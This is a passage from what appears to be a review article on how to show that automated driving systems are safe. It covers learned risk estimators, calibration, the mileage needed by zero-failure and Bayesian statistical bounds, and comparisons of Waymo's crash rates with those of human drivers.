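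Patel's discussion of the results suggests that the software may have used the actual gap instead of the required one. It describes a minimum distance that shrinks when the following car speeds up, which fits the actual gap better. If so, the car 5 m behind at 30 m/s would get S3 and C3. The same driver could receive either the lowest or the highest rating, depending on which gap the software used, and a model could reproduce either set of labels with 99.9% accuracy.

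Patel then tried the models on a straight road, with a heavier car and speeds from 12 to 36 m/s:

| Scenario | Event |
|---|---|
| S2 | The car accelerates when it shouldn't |
| S3 | The vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop in heavy rain |
| S4 | Another vehicle cuts in |
| S5 | The vehicle ahead leaves the lane |

These events were not in the models' training data. Patel presents the results as graphs and says the boosted trees followed the labels closely, with some lag during sudden changes. In S3 at 27 m/s, for instance, the model predicted C3 late. In S5, after the vehicle ahead had left, the model rated severity as S0 but controllability as C3. Patel suggests that the car may have been adjusting to the new situation or reacting to something else.

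The rain scenario shows another weakness of the labels. Its road has a friction coefficient of 0.3, so a car can brake at only about 2.9 m/s². Friction is not among the eight features, and the formula for the minimum distance assumes that the following car can always brake at 3.8 m/s² or more. A model can therefore match the labels in S3 and still underestimate how far the car would slide.

Patel acknowledges that LADRI depends on accurate and timely sensor data, may do worse in rare situations and may not transfer from one stretch of highway to another. Patel also says it is unclear whether the model has learned causes or only correlations. The framework is mainly meant to help engineers find hazards during development, where a wrong rating does less harm than it would on the road. Using it to guide driving decisions in traffic would require much stronger evidence.

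### Learning without a formula

Patel used a formula because nobody can observe the true risk at a given moment of driving. We can observe only the outcome, and a single outcome is little evidence of how likely it was. A driver who stays 5 m behind another car at 30 m/s may get home safely, and a careful driver may still be hit.

The alternatives to a formula have problems too. People can rate scenes by eye, but *Beta Distribution Learning for Reliable Roadway Crash Risk Assessment* (2025), which concerns the risk of stretches of road, warns that such ratings are expensive and can be biased. Crash records are more objective, but crashes are rare. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) add in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* that a crash label applies to the whole recording, so the moment of impact gets the same label as a moment several seconds earlier, when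 little may have been wrong.

Jiao, Calvert and colleagues use no labels in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (2025), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2026). Their Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM) learns from recordings of ordinary driving which gaps drivers usually keep in a given context, and rates unusually small gaps as risky. Suppose the median gap in some context is 30 m, and the natural logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. A gap of 10 m is then smaller than 98.6% of gaps in that context, so its score is 0.986.

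Jiao defends this approach in *Propositions accompanying the dissertation Proactive Collision Risk Quantification in Multi-directional Traffic Interactions*, arguing that we can learn more about risk from interactions without a collision than from those with one. Interactions without a collision are also far more common. But Li and colleagues object that behaviour can be unusual but harmless, or common but dangerous. For example, if most drivers on a foggy motorway follow too closely, GSSM will treat their gaps as normal.

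Li and colleagues train a model on comparisons instead. They cannot say how dangerous a moment is, but they can often say which of two moments is more dangerous. They use three kinds of pairs:

- In a recording that ends in a crash or near-crash, a later moment is usually more dangerous than an earlier one.
- A moment from such a recording is more dangerous than a moment from uneventful driving.
- A moment becomes more dangerous if someone alters one physical quantity for the worse, for example by reducing the gap.

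The model gives each moment a score, R. The predicted probability that moment A is more dangerous than moment B is:

e^R(A) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If moment A scores 2 and moment B scores 0, the model gives an 88% probability that A is more dangerous. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the comparisons. Because comparisons don't set the overall scale, another rule assigns a fixed high score to moments just before impact.

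The data came from a study of 100 cars that covered about two million miles. This enormous amount of driving yielded 180 usable dangerous sequences, to which Li and colleagues added 129 safe ones. The table compares their model with GSSM and two formulas. The false-alarm rate is an average over settings that catch between 90% and 100% of the dangerous sequences, and the warning time comes from settings at which at least 90% of the warnings are correct:

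| Method | Safe sequences flagged | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision in two dimensions | 19.9% | 3.29 s |
| GSSM | 17.2% | 3.49 s |
| Deceleration needed to evade | 16.1% | 3.45 s |
| Network trained on comparisons | 2.9% | 4.32 s |

This is a large improvement, and Li and colleagues also report gains on crashes from SHRP2, a much larger driving study they didn't use for training. Part of the advantage in the table is expected, because their network had trained on dangerous events from the same 100 cars, whereas GSSM learns from ordinary driving. The team also excluded sequences with braking harder than 1.5 m/s² from the safe group, which removed many of the borderline cases that an estimator would meet in traffic.

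Dangerous sequences make up 58% of this data set but only a tiny share of real driving. In one setting, the network catches at least 90% of them and 99.43% of its warnings are correct, which implies that it flags about 0.7% of the safe sequences. If one sequence in 1,000 on the road were dangerous, then in 100,000 sequences the network would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 720 false alarms, so only one warning in nine would be correct. The true false-alarm rate could easily be higher or lower, because 129 safe sequences are too few to measure such a small rate precisely.

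### From a score to a probability

Li and colleagues argue that a warning system only needs to rank situations correctly by risk. That is true if someone can choose the warning threshold by trial and error. But a car can't use a ranking alone to decide whether a manoeuvre is safe enough, because the riskiest of ten manoeuvres could have a one in ten or a one in ten million chance of ending in a crash.

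Estimated probabilities are useful only if they are well calibrated. Of all the manoeuvres that an estimator rates at 10%, about 10% should lead to a collision if the car carries them out. *CoSel* (2026) describes an end-to-end driving system that can also use detections from roadside sensors and plans shared by other vehicles. Its developers checked 5,962 moments from two simulated towns. For each one they projected 15 constant-speed paths and counted how many touched another road user's recorded path. With the car's own and the roadside sensors, the results in the middle and upper range were:

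| Predicted risk | Observed frequency of contact |
|---|---|
| 35% | 24% |
| 65% | 46% |
| 75% | 57% |

Here the estimator was too pessimistic, which would make a car over-cautious. The more serious errors were among paths with a predicted risk of zero. When the system used only the car's own sensors, 7.1% of these paths hit someone. Roadside sensors reduced this to 2.9%, and shared plans to 2.4%. An average can hide the errors that matter most for safety. The average calibration error was slightly lower with only the car's own sensors (7.4 percentage points) than with all the extra information (7.9).

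*CoSel* is unusual in publishing such figures. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) concerns planners that accept only paths whose estimated collision probability is below a limit. It finds no systematic evaluation of whether these probabilities match how often collisions occur when the planner is in control. Several studies have found far fewer collisions than the limit allows, which means the vehicle is too cautious and may freeze in busy surroundings.

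Uncertainty can also make a planner take too much risk, an effect known as probability dilution. Suppose a car 2 m wide is heading straight for the spot where its sensors place a pedestrian. If the standard deviation of the pedestrian's sideways position is 1 m, the estimated chance that the person is in the car's path is 68%. With poorer sensors and a standard deviation of 10 m, the chance falls to 8%, and at 50 m it is 1.6%. A planner that stops when the chance exceeds 5% would stop in the first two cases but drive on in the third, even though the pedestrian's position is most uncertain in that case.

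Very low probabilities are the hardest to check because the collisions needed to confirm them are so rare. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews studies that instead extrapolate from near misses using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events. Researchers record measures such as the time to collision, fit a curve to the most dangerous values and extend it to zero, the point of contact. One group applied this method to sensor data from automated vehicles on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The method yields a crash probability, but it relies on crashes being a more extreme form of the same near misses, and a driver who is asleep may crash without having had any near misses that day.

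Risk depends on the severity of a collision as well as its probability. Jiao argues that estimating probability should take priority over estimating severity, which is sensible while the car can still avoid every collision. Once it has to choose between braking, which would still cause a minor collision, and swerving towards a cyclist, severity becomes decisive. In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) combine probability and severity, and allow different severity functions for frontal and side collisions. They criticize existing methods for relying on empirical modelling or severe approximations.

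### When the car acts on the estimate

Calibration is even harder to check once the estimate influences the driving. Suppose an estimator gives an 80% risk of collision in each of 100 situations, and the car brakes every time. If the estimates are correct, about 80 of the situations would lead to a collision without braking. If braking prevents 95% of those collisions, about four will still happen. If the true risk is only 20%, about one will. That difference is too small to show reliably whether the estimator is correct or exaggerates the risk fourfold. If developers then use recordings of these situations as examples of safe driving, the next model may learn that such situations are harmless.

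Developers can avoid this by running the estimator in the background while something else drives, but it then measures the risk for that other driver. A model trained on the 100-car study has human reactions built into its scores, and a gap that is dangerous for a person who takes a second to react may be safe for a computer that reacts in a tenth of a second. Other road users react as well. In the *CoSel* test they followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so some of the collisions counted might not have happened in real traffic.

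### The case for an extra channel

Feth and colleagues recommended their network only as an addition to more conservative systems, and argued that it would be useful because it works differently. A camera-based network may detect a danger that a formula fed by radar or laser scanners misses. They also suggested that an end-to-end driving system could produce a risk rating alongside its steering commands, so that engineers could check whether the two agree. If the system accelerates while rating the scene as very dangerous, at least one of its outputs is wrong. But this check would not help if the system failed to detect a pedestrian, because both outputs come from the same network.

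Schneider and colleagues similarly place learned estimators in the outer layers of protection, with a simple conventional mechanism as the last layer. Ideally, the outer layers work so well that the last one rarely has to act. Because safety depends on the last layer, the learned estimators don't need the same proof.

This is a good defence, but a different kind of sensor is not enough. The extra channel must also have few false alarms, and its misses must fall in different situations from those of the main system. A device that classified every scene as critical would miss nothing, but it would make the car undrivable. Suppose a conventional system misses one critical situation in 1,000. If the network of Feth and colleagues missed 12.7% of those independently, and either system could trigger braking, the combination would miss only about one in 7,900. But the car would also brake in at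 least 65% of uncritical scenes.

The defence also applies only when the estimator makes the car more careful, which even an unproven estimator can do safely as long as the extra caution doesn't itself cause accidents. But engineers mainly want dynamic risk assessment so that the car can keep a 20 m gap instead of 45 m when the risk is low. To allow that, developers have to rely on the low risk ratings, for which they have the least evidence.

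## How many miles of driving would prove a system safe?

A developer who cannot show that the risk estimator is right could instead let the whole car drive and count the deaths. This tests all the parts together, learned or not, and doesn't require anyone to understand how the software works. But human drivers in the US cover about 90 million miles per death, so even a system more dangerous than a person could drive a very long way before killing anyone.

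### The zero-failure bound

Suppose an ADS has the same small probability p of a fatal failure in every mile, and that no mile affects any other. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is very nearly e^(−pn). Testers want n to be so large that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would have at most a small chance, α, of getting that far. Setting e^(−pn) equal to α gives the zero-failure bound:

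n = −ln(α) ÷ p

Driving n miles without a failure then shows, with confidence 1 − α, that the failure rate is below p. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the required distance is about 3/p miles.

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. An automated driving system would have to drive about 272 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, or about 419 million miles for 99% confidence.

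*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, contains the best-known version of this calculation. It used the 2013 death rate to arrive at 275 million miles. Because 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, the report concluded that developers could not show that a system was safe by test driving it before release. Fleets have since grown, and 3,000 robotaxis each covering 50,000 miles a year would finish in under two years. But the public would be riding in them and walking in front of them all that time, so the evidence would come too late to justify the release.

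Testing how often a system causes less serious events takes far less driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Such tests would not establish how often the system causes deaths, because a system that rarely scrapes a bumper may still fail to see a stopped truck at motorway speed.

A confidence of 95% also doesn't mean that the car is 95% likely to be safe. It means that a car no safer than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of passing. Good cars can fail the same test:

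| Car's true death rate | Chance of 272 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 5% |
| Half the human rate | 22% |
| A tenth of the human rate | 74% |
| A hundredth of the human rate | 97% |

### When someone dies

Testers can allow for some deaths, but they then need more miles to reach the same 95% confidence:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
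| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |
| 10 | 1.54 billion |

Testers have to choose the row before they start. Suppose they plan for no deaths, one occurs, and they extend the test to 431 million miles. A car exactly as dangerous as human drivers now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Each further extension raises it again. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) therefore require a new test after a failure, and if the failure was serious enough, the system must be changed first. Sequential testing, which sets stopping rules in advance, lets testers continue after a failure. That flexibility is its main benefit, since it seldom shortens a test in which nothing goes wrong.

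Showing an improvement over human drivers takes much longer than showing that the car is no worse. If h is the human death rate and r is the car's, Kalra and Paddock's formula is:

n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (h − r))²

Showing that a car's death rate is 20% below the 2025 rate for human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, would take about 11 billion miles. Over that distance, the car would be involved in about 99 deaths and human drivers in about 124, and testers need numbers of that size to tell the two apart. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis would need 75 years to drive that far. For an improvement of only 5%, Kalra and Paddock's figure was 215 billion miles.

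The human death rate also changes over time. It was 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021 and 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. Using the 2026 rate would raise the required distance from 272 million miles to 294 million. Location matters even more. The required distance is 637 million miles with Rhode Island's 2025 rate (0.47) and 188 million with New Mexico's (1.59). These averages also include motorcyclists and roads outside the car's ODD, so a fair test needs the human rate for the same kind of driving.

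### What the bound takes for granted

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) accept that, in many practical cases, it is a reasonable approximation to assume every mile carries the same risk, independently of the others. One argument they suggest is that if a simple conventional safeguard prevents most accidents, the car's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while the learned parts change. Changes to the learned parts still alter which failures the safeguard has to catch.

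Risk varies from mile to mile, so the test miles need to be a fair sample of the miles the car will later drive, and often they aren't. Suppose a car's death rate is 0.5 per 100 million miles on clear roads and 50 in snow, and that 2% of its future miles will be in snow. Its overall rate will be 1.49, higher than that of human drivers. If the testers avoid snow, the car has a 26% chance of passing the 272-million-mile test, about five times the error rate they meant to allow. The same problem occurs when a developer tests in one city and then launches in another with worse weather or more cyclists.

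The miles are also not independent. When 1,000 cars with the same software pass the same junction every day, the millionth pass adds much less evidence than the first. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated that if a cautious assessor has some doubt about independence, the confidence they can justify rises at first as failure-free evidence builds up, but later falls towards zero. A very long run of successes might mean the system is good, or that it has stayed in easy conditions.

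Software updates are a more basic problem. Strictly, the bound applies to a single version of the software, so every significant update resets the mileage count to zero. Retraining can change a network's response to any image, so miles driven with the old network are not direct evidence about the new one.

A car that adjusts its following distance to its own risk estimate can change its failure rate without a software update. Suppose its death rate is 0.4 per 100 million miles when it keeps long gaps, and 2 when it estimates that the risk is low and keeps short ones. In a winter test, it keeps short gaps on 10% of its miles, so its overall rate is 0.56, about half the human rate. In summer, it classifies more situations as low-risk and keeps short gaps on half its miles, which raises its rate to 1.2, worse than human drivers. Testers would have to record how often the car used each gap and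 show that the mix would stay the same after release.

### Adding what engineers already know

The zero-failure bound ignores everything engineers learned before the road test, whereas Bayesian inference includes it. An assessor first assigns probabilities to different failure rates, called the prior, and then updates them with the test results. This gives the probability that the car is safe enough, which is what most people want to know. But when a test produces few or no deaths, that probability depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete prior.

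In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor only has to state a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a floor below which no car's rate could fall. Many priors fit these two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to tests in which some failures occur.

If nobody dies, this worst prior has only two possibilities. With probability θ the car exactly meets the goal, and otherwise its rate is just above p, the limit that the test is meant to rule out. Such a car is unsafe but as hard as possible to distinguish from a safe one. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is below p is:

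θe^(−εn) ÷ (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

In Zhao and colleagues' example, p is the human death rate of 2013 and the goal is to be 100 times safer. They give the results for prior confidences of 10% and 90%, and the formula yields the other two rows:

| Confidence before the test that the goal is met | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
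| 95% | 0 |

The mileage in the last row is lower because the assessor is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a person, and so has little left to learn about whether it is at least as safe. The 69 million miles are enough only if that initial belief is sound.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the 90% on a safety subsystem without machine learning, simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means. The assessor would check what share of similarly verified systems later proved free of dangerous faults. This is a sensible starting point, but the 90% has to apply to the whole car, and the car's learned parts don't yet have a long enough record to provide such a percentage.

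A single death greatly increases the number of miles the method requires. The assessor has said only that a good car's rate lies somewhere between the floor (here, one death in 10¹⁵ miles) and the goal. After a death, the most sceptical reading is that a good car's rate would be at the floor, so a good car would almost certainly never have killed anyone. On that reading, the death is strong evidence against the car. With a prior confidence of 90%, the requirement rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, whereas the ordinary calculation for one death gives 435 million. If the floor were one death in 10¹² miles, the requirement would be about 0.9 billion. The choice between these two floors therefore changes the requirement by more than 600 million miles, although no road test could tell them apart.

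### Carrying evidence over to a new version

The same method can give partial credit for miles that an earlier version drove, or that the same version drove in another city. The assessor has to state how sure they are that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
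|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The 170 million miles are more than the 69 million that the old version needed from the start, because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version was safe. The assessor has only the comparison with the old version as evidence for the new one.

Even a 1% doubt is a problem for a developer who updates often. The fleet of 3,000 robotaxis drives 12.5 million miles a month, so with monthly updates it would never complete the 19 million miles. Developers can reduce the doubt by replaying recorded drives through the new software, which Betschinske and colleagues describe as common practice in the industry. They add that replaying old drives can no longer replace new driving if the sensors change.

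A falling rate of disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the system, is poor evidence that a self-driving car is safe. Drivers may take over less often because the system has improved, or because they have come to trust it too much. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, studied how the rate changed over 51 months of test driving by Waymo, the robotaxi company, while it kept updating its software. In their later paper, they recommend using forecasts of this rate for planning but not for deciding whether a car is safe.

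### Validation targets under ISO 21448

An annex of ISO 21448 uses the zero-failure bound to turn an acceptance criterion into a validation target, in this case a distance to drive. Its example is an automatic emergency-braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason, and the criterion is that it must not do so more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

If people caused one such collision per million miles (an invented figure), testers would need 3 million miles without any false braking to reach 95% confidence. ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe a confidence level, but according to Betschinske and colleagues its example uses 67%, which would take only 1.1 million miles.

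The developer can shorten the test by accounting for how rarely false braking causes a collision. If another car is close behind in one case in ten, and its driver fails to stop in half of those, only one false braking in 20 causes a collision. One false braking every 50,000 miles is therefore acceptable, and the required test distance falls to 150,000 miles. This adjustment is reasonable for a system that acts for a second or two while a person drives. An ADS drives all the time and influences how often another car is close behind, so the one-in-ten figure may change from one version to the next.

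Betschinske and colleagues, who worked with the car-parts maker Continental, reviewed ten ways to cut the mileage, including this one, Bayesian statistics, redundant sensors and simulation. None was both broadly accepted and fully formalised, and none could replace road testing altogether. They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, under which about as much test driving is appropriate for Level 3 as for current Level 2 systems. Developers could feasibly drive that distance, but not the far larger one that the usual derivation gives for Level 3.

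### What the test records leave out

All these calculations start from a count of failures, which may leave out something important. Salako and Muhammad consider a runtime monitor that either allows a planned action or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous action. Their assessor begins 90% sure that the monitor fails at most about once in nine billion decisions. The monitor then works without failure until the assessor is 95% confident that its failure rate is below some limit, and then it fails once. Salako and Muhammad ask how many more correct decisions would restore the 95% confidence.

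If the records show that a failure occurred but not which kind, the number needed levels off at around 9 billion for very long tests. If they also show the kind, the assessor may need about 10 trillion, roughly a thousand times as many, after an initial run of 900 billion. If the assessor thinks a good monitor might never make this kind of mistake, no number is enough. As with a death on the road, a failure that a good system would almost never have is strong evidence that the system is bad.

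Here, using only the total number of failures gives a more favourable verdict than using detailed records, so an assessor can't assume that relying on the total is cautious. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the result for every possible mix of failures and using the lowest. Their figures are worst cases for a hypothetical monitor, and they don't convert failed decisions into crashes. When there were no failures, the level of detail made no difference.

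Better records would help, but when the monitor makes the car brake, an assessor still has to use simulation to decide whether braking was necessary.

### A certificate for one in a billion

Testing a component on images is much faster than driving. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate based on such tests. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions to be covered. The developer then takes images that the network classifies correctly, alters each one at random within that range, for example with glare or a scratched lens, and records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer. The developer fits a normal curve to these values to estimate the probability that the network chooses a wrong answer, averages these probabilities over all the images, and adds a margin for sampling error.

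The proposal has real advantages. The authority must state in public how much risk it accepts, outside assessors can repeat the test without access to the network's weights, and a developer can run it again after each update. But its example target, borrowed from aviation, is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, and the proposed margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. This limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, whatever the distribution. For a margin t, the number of samples is:

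n = −ln(α) ÷ 2t²

The margin is squared, which makes an enormous difference when it is so small:

| Method | Samples for 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence | Time at a million images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure bound | 4.6 billion | 77 minutes |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 73,000 years |

Levy and Perl say developers can calculate the required sample size in advance, but don't give the number themselves. They acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative. Switching to the zero-failure bound would make the computing easy, but the developer would still need 4.6 billion independent samples. Altering one photograph a thousand times doesn't produce a thousand independent samples, because every copy shows the same pedestrian.

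The method's reliance on a normal curve is another weakness. A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the middle of the curve, where an ordinary sample contains no data to check the curve's shape. Levy and Perl cite a comparison on a language model in which the method estimated 94.44% and the true value was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small for most purposes, but it is 1.7 million times as large as 10⁻⁹.

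The target is also a rate per hour, but the test measures errors per image, and a camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. Levy and Perl describe how the certificate would work for an emergency-braking camera, but they report no measurements from one. Because the procedure starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, it would leave out the pedestrian in the dark coat whom the network misses even with a clean lens and no glare.

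## What have driverless fleets and their crashes shown?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. This is almost exactly the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the US average. But Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit several vehicles at a San Francisco junction, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another vehicle died. The mileage provides much better evidence about injuries, which are common enough to compare.

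### Injury rates

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but not the miles those vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and uses it to compare its crash rates with those of human drivers.

The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage data for the areas where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Dense districts have more crashes, so Waymo weights the benchmark toward the places where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to police. With these adjustments, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.67, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be 74%.

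Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found an 80% lower injury-crash rate, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The estimate has barely changed since then, although the mileage has grown 38-fold.

The most detailed outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that US insurers fund. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles. The judgements are subjective and Waymo still supplies the mileage figures, but this method doesn't require correcting the human crash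 rate for unreported crashes.

A third comparison uses liability insurance claims, from a study of 25.3 million miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re did with Waymo. Human Progress' *Waymo is safer than even the most advanced human driven vehicles* quotes the study's counts of nine property damage claims, where human drivers would be expected to have 78, and two injury claims, where they would be expected to have 26. Both injury claims were still open. Liability claims mainly cover crashes for which someone holds Waymo responsible, so they leave out many of the crashes in the other two comparisons.

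| Analysis | Outcome | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |
| Waymo | Any injury | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 77–85% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Crash worth reporting to the police | 68% | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Non-fatal injury | 81% | 68–89% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | Property-damage claim | 88% | 78–95% |
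| Swiss Re and Waymo | Injury claim | 92% | 72–99% |

The intervals for Waymo's data and the insurance claims are based on the published counts and reflect only chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes or claims. They leave out errors in the human benchmark, which may be larger than that variation.

The top row is based on about three crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo uses police reports to confirm how severe a crash was, and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If five such cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 86%.

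### Which crashes remain

Waymo's improvement varies greatly by type of crash. These are the main types that caused an injury:

| Type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
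| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about a sixth of the injury crashes expected with human drivers. In most of them, another driver probably hit the Waymo. Among the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, the Waymo was the car in front in 13 and the car behind in two. Waymo's rate of hitting the vehicle ahead was 91% lower than for human drivers. Its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower, but the uncertainty interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

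The rear-end figures also show how a study without mileage data can mislead. The rate of these crashes fell by 48%, yet their share of all injury crashes nearly tripled because other types fell even more. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, a peer-reviewed 2024 study, found that automated vehicles did better than human drivers in most situations, but had 5.25 times the odds of an accident at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times the odds when turning. Without mileage for those conditions, readers cannot tell whether such accidents are more frequent per mile or only make up a larger share of automated vehicles' accidents. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* also compares shares, and acknowledges that they do not measure rates.

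For every company except Waymo, outsiders have almost nothing but proportions of crashes. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the other companies don't release the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo's results therefore cannot support a claim about driverless cars in general.

### Which human drivers?

The size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap. Waymo's figure also reflects the busy districts where its cars mostly drive, whereas Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in the city, while Teoh and colleagues' figures give 76% fewer injury crashes and only 35% fewer crashes when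 all those worth reporting are counted.

Waymo has a good reason to adjust the human crash rate for location. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, explains that when Waymo's service expanded to all of San Francisco, its cars spent more time in districts with many crashes. The human crash rate for the places where it drove rose to over 30% above the county average, so a comparison with the unadjusted average would have made Waymo look worse than it was. But the adjustment also makes the result depend on a model of where people crash.

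Philip Koopman, an engineer who has long studied automated vehicle safety, has a more basic objection. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2026), he argued that it is unfair to compare a new robotaxi on good roads with all human drivers, including drunk drivers, teenagers and people in 20-year-old cars. A careful driver in a modern car would be a harder standard to beat.

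The Swiss Re study partly answers this with a separate comparison between Waymo and recent car models only. The reductions were still 86% for property damage and 90% for injury, according to Waymo (2024). Newer cars explain little of the difference. Drunk and distracted drivers are harder to remove from the benchmark, because nobody records how many miles they drive. But sober, attentive drivers would need a crash rate less than a fifth of the average to cancel out an 82% reduction.

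Waymo argues that the average driver is the right benchmark for judging the effect of robotaxis on today's roads. That benchmark is reasonable for a question about public health, but beating it doesn't establish that the cars drive as well as they should. Teoh and colleagues likewise say that a lower crash rate than humans' does not by itself make a fleet safe.

Comparing robotaxis with professional drivers has already caused a dispute. Impact NYC, a New York group, reported that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire cars but a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Miller (2026) rejects the finding. Waymo says no public data exist for calculating a reliable crash rate for taxis or ride-hailing cars.

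Counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles can even reverse a result. If two cars collide, police count one crash, but two vehicles have crashed. In 2022, the US had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi fleet's crash rate counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so a fleet with 3.3 crashes per million miles would match human drivers. It would look 74% worse if researchers compared it with the 1.9 figure.

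### Are there enough miles to judge deaths?

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to show a difference in fatal crashes, and figures from Teoh and colleagues support this. They counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 6% chance of being in two or fewer, which is just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

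This calculation counts vehicles in fatal crashes, regardless of fault. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman complains that people say a company has had "no fatal crashes" when they mean none that were its fault. Excluding crashes that others caused would make Waymo's record look better, but the human benchmark includes them.

Waymo will probably soon have driven enough miles to support a claim about the safety of all its driving so far. It is harder to tell whether that claim would also apply to its current software.

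### Changing software and remote staff

Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that every software update may invalidate earlier experience, and suggests that updates may come weekly. Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, partly agree. They write that a record of all miles driven doesn't necessarily describe the version now on the road, and that a company may never drive enough miles with one version to judge it. They suggest also reporting results for a moving window of recent miles.

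Waymo's mileage shows how long such a window would have to be. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles in four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025. The company drove another 92 million there in the next six months, or about 3.5 million a week. Human drivers would be in about 0.75 serious-injury crashes over that weekly distance. A new version would therefore need about four weeks without such a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than human drivers, so weekly updates would not leave enough time.

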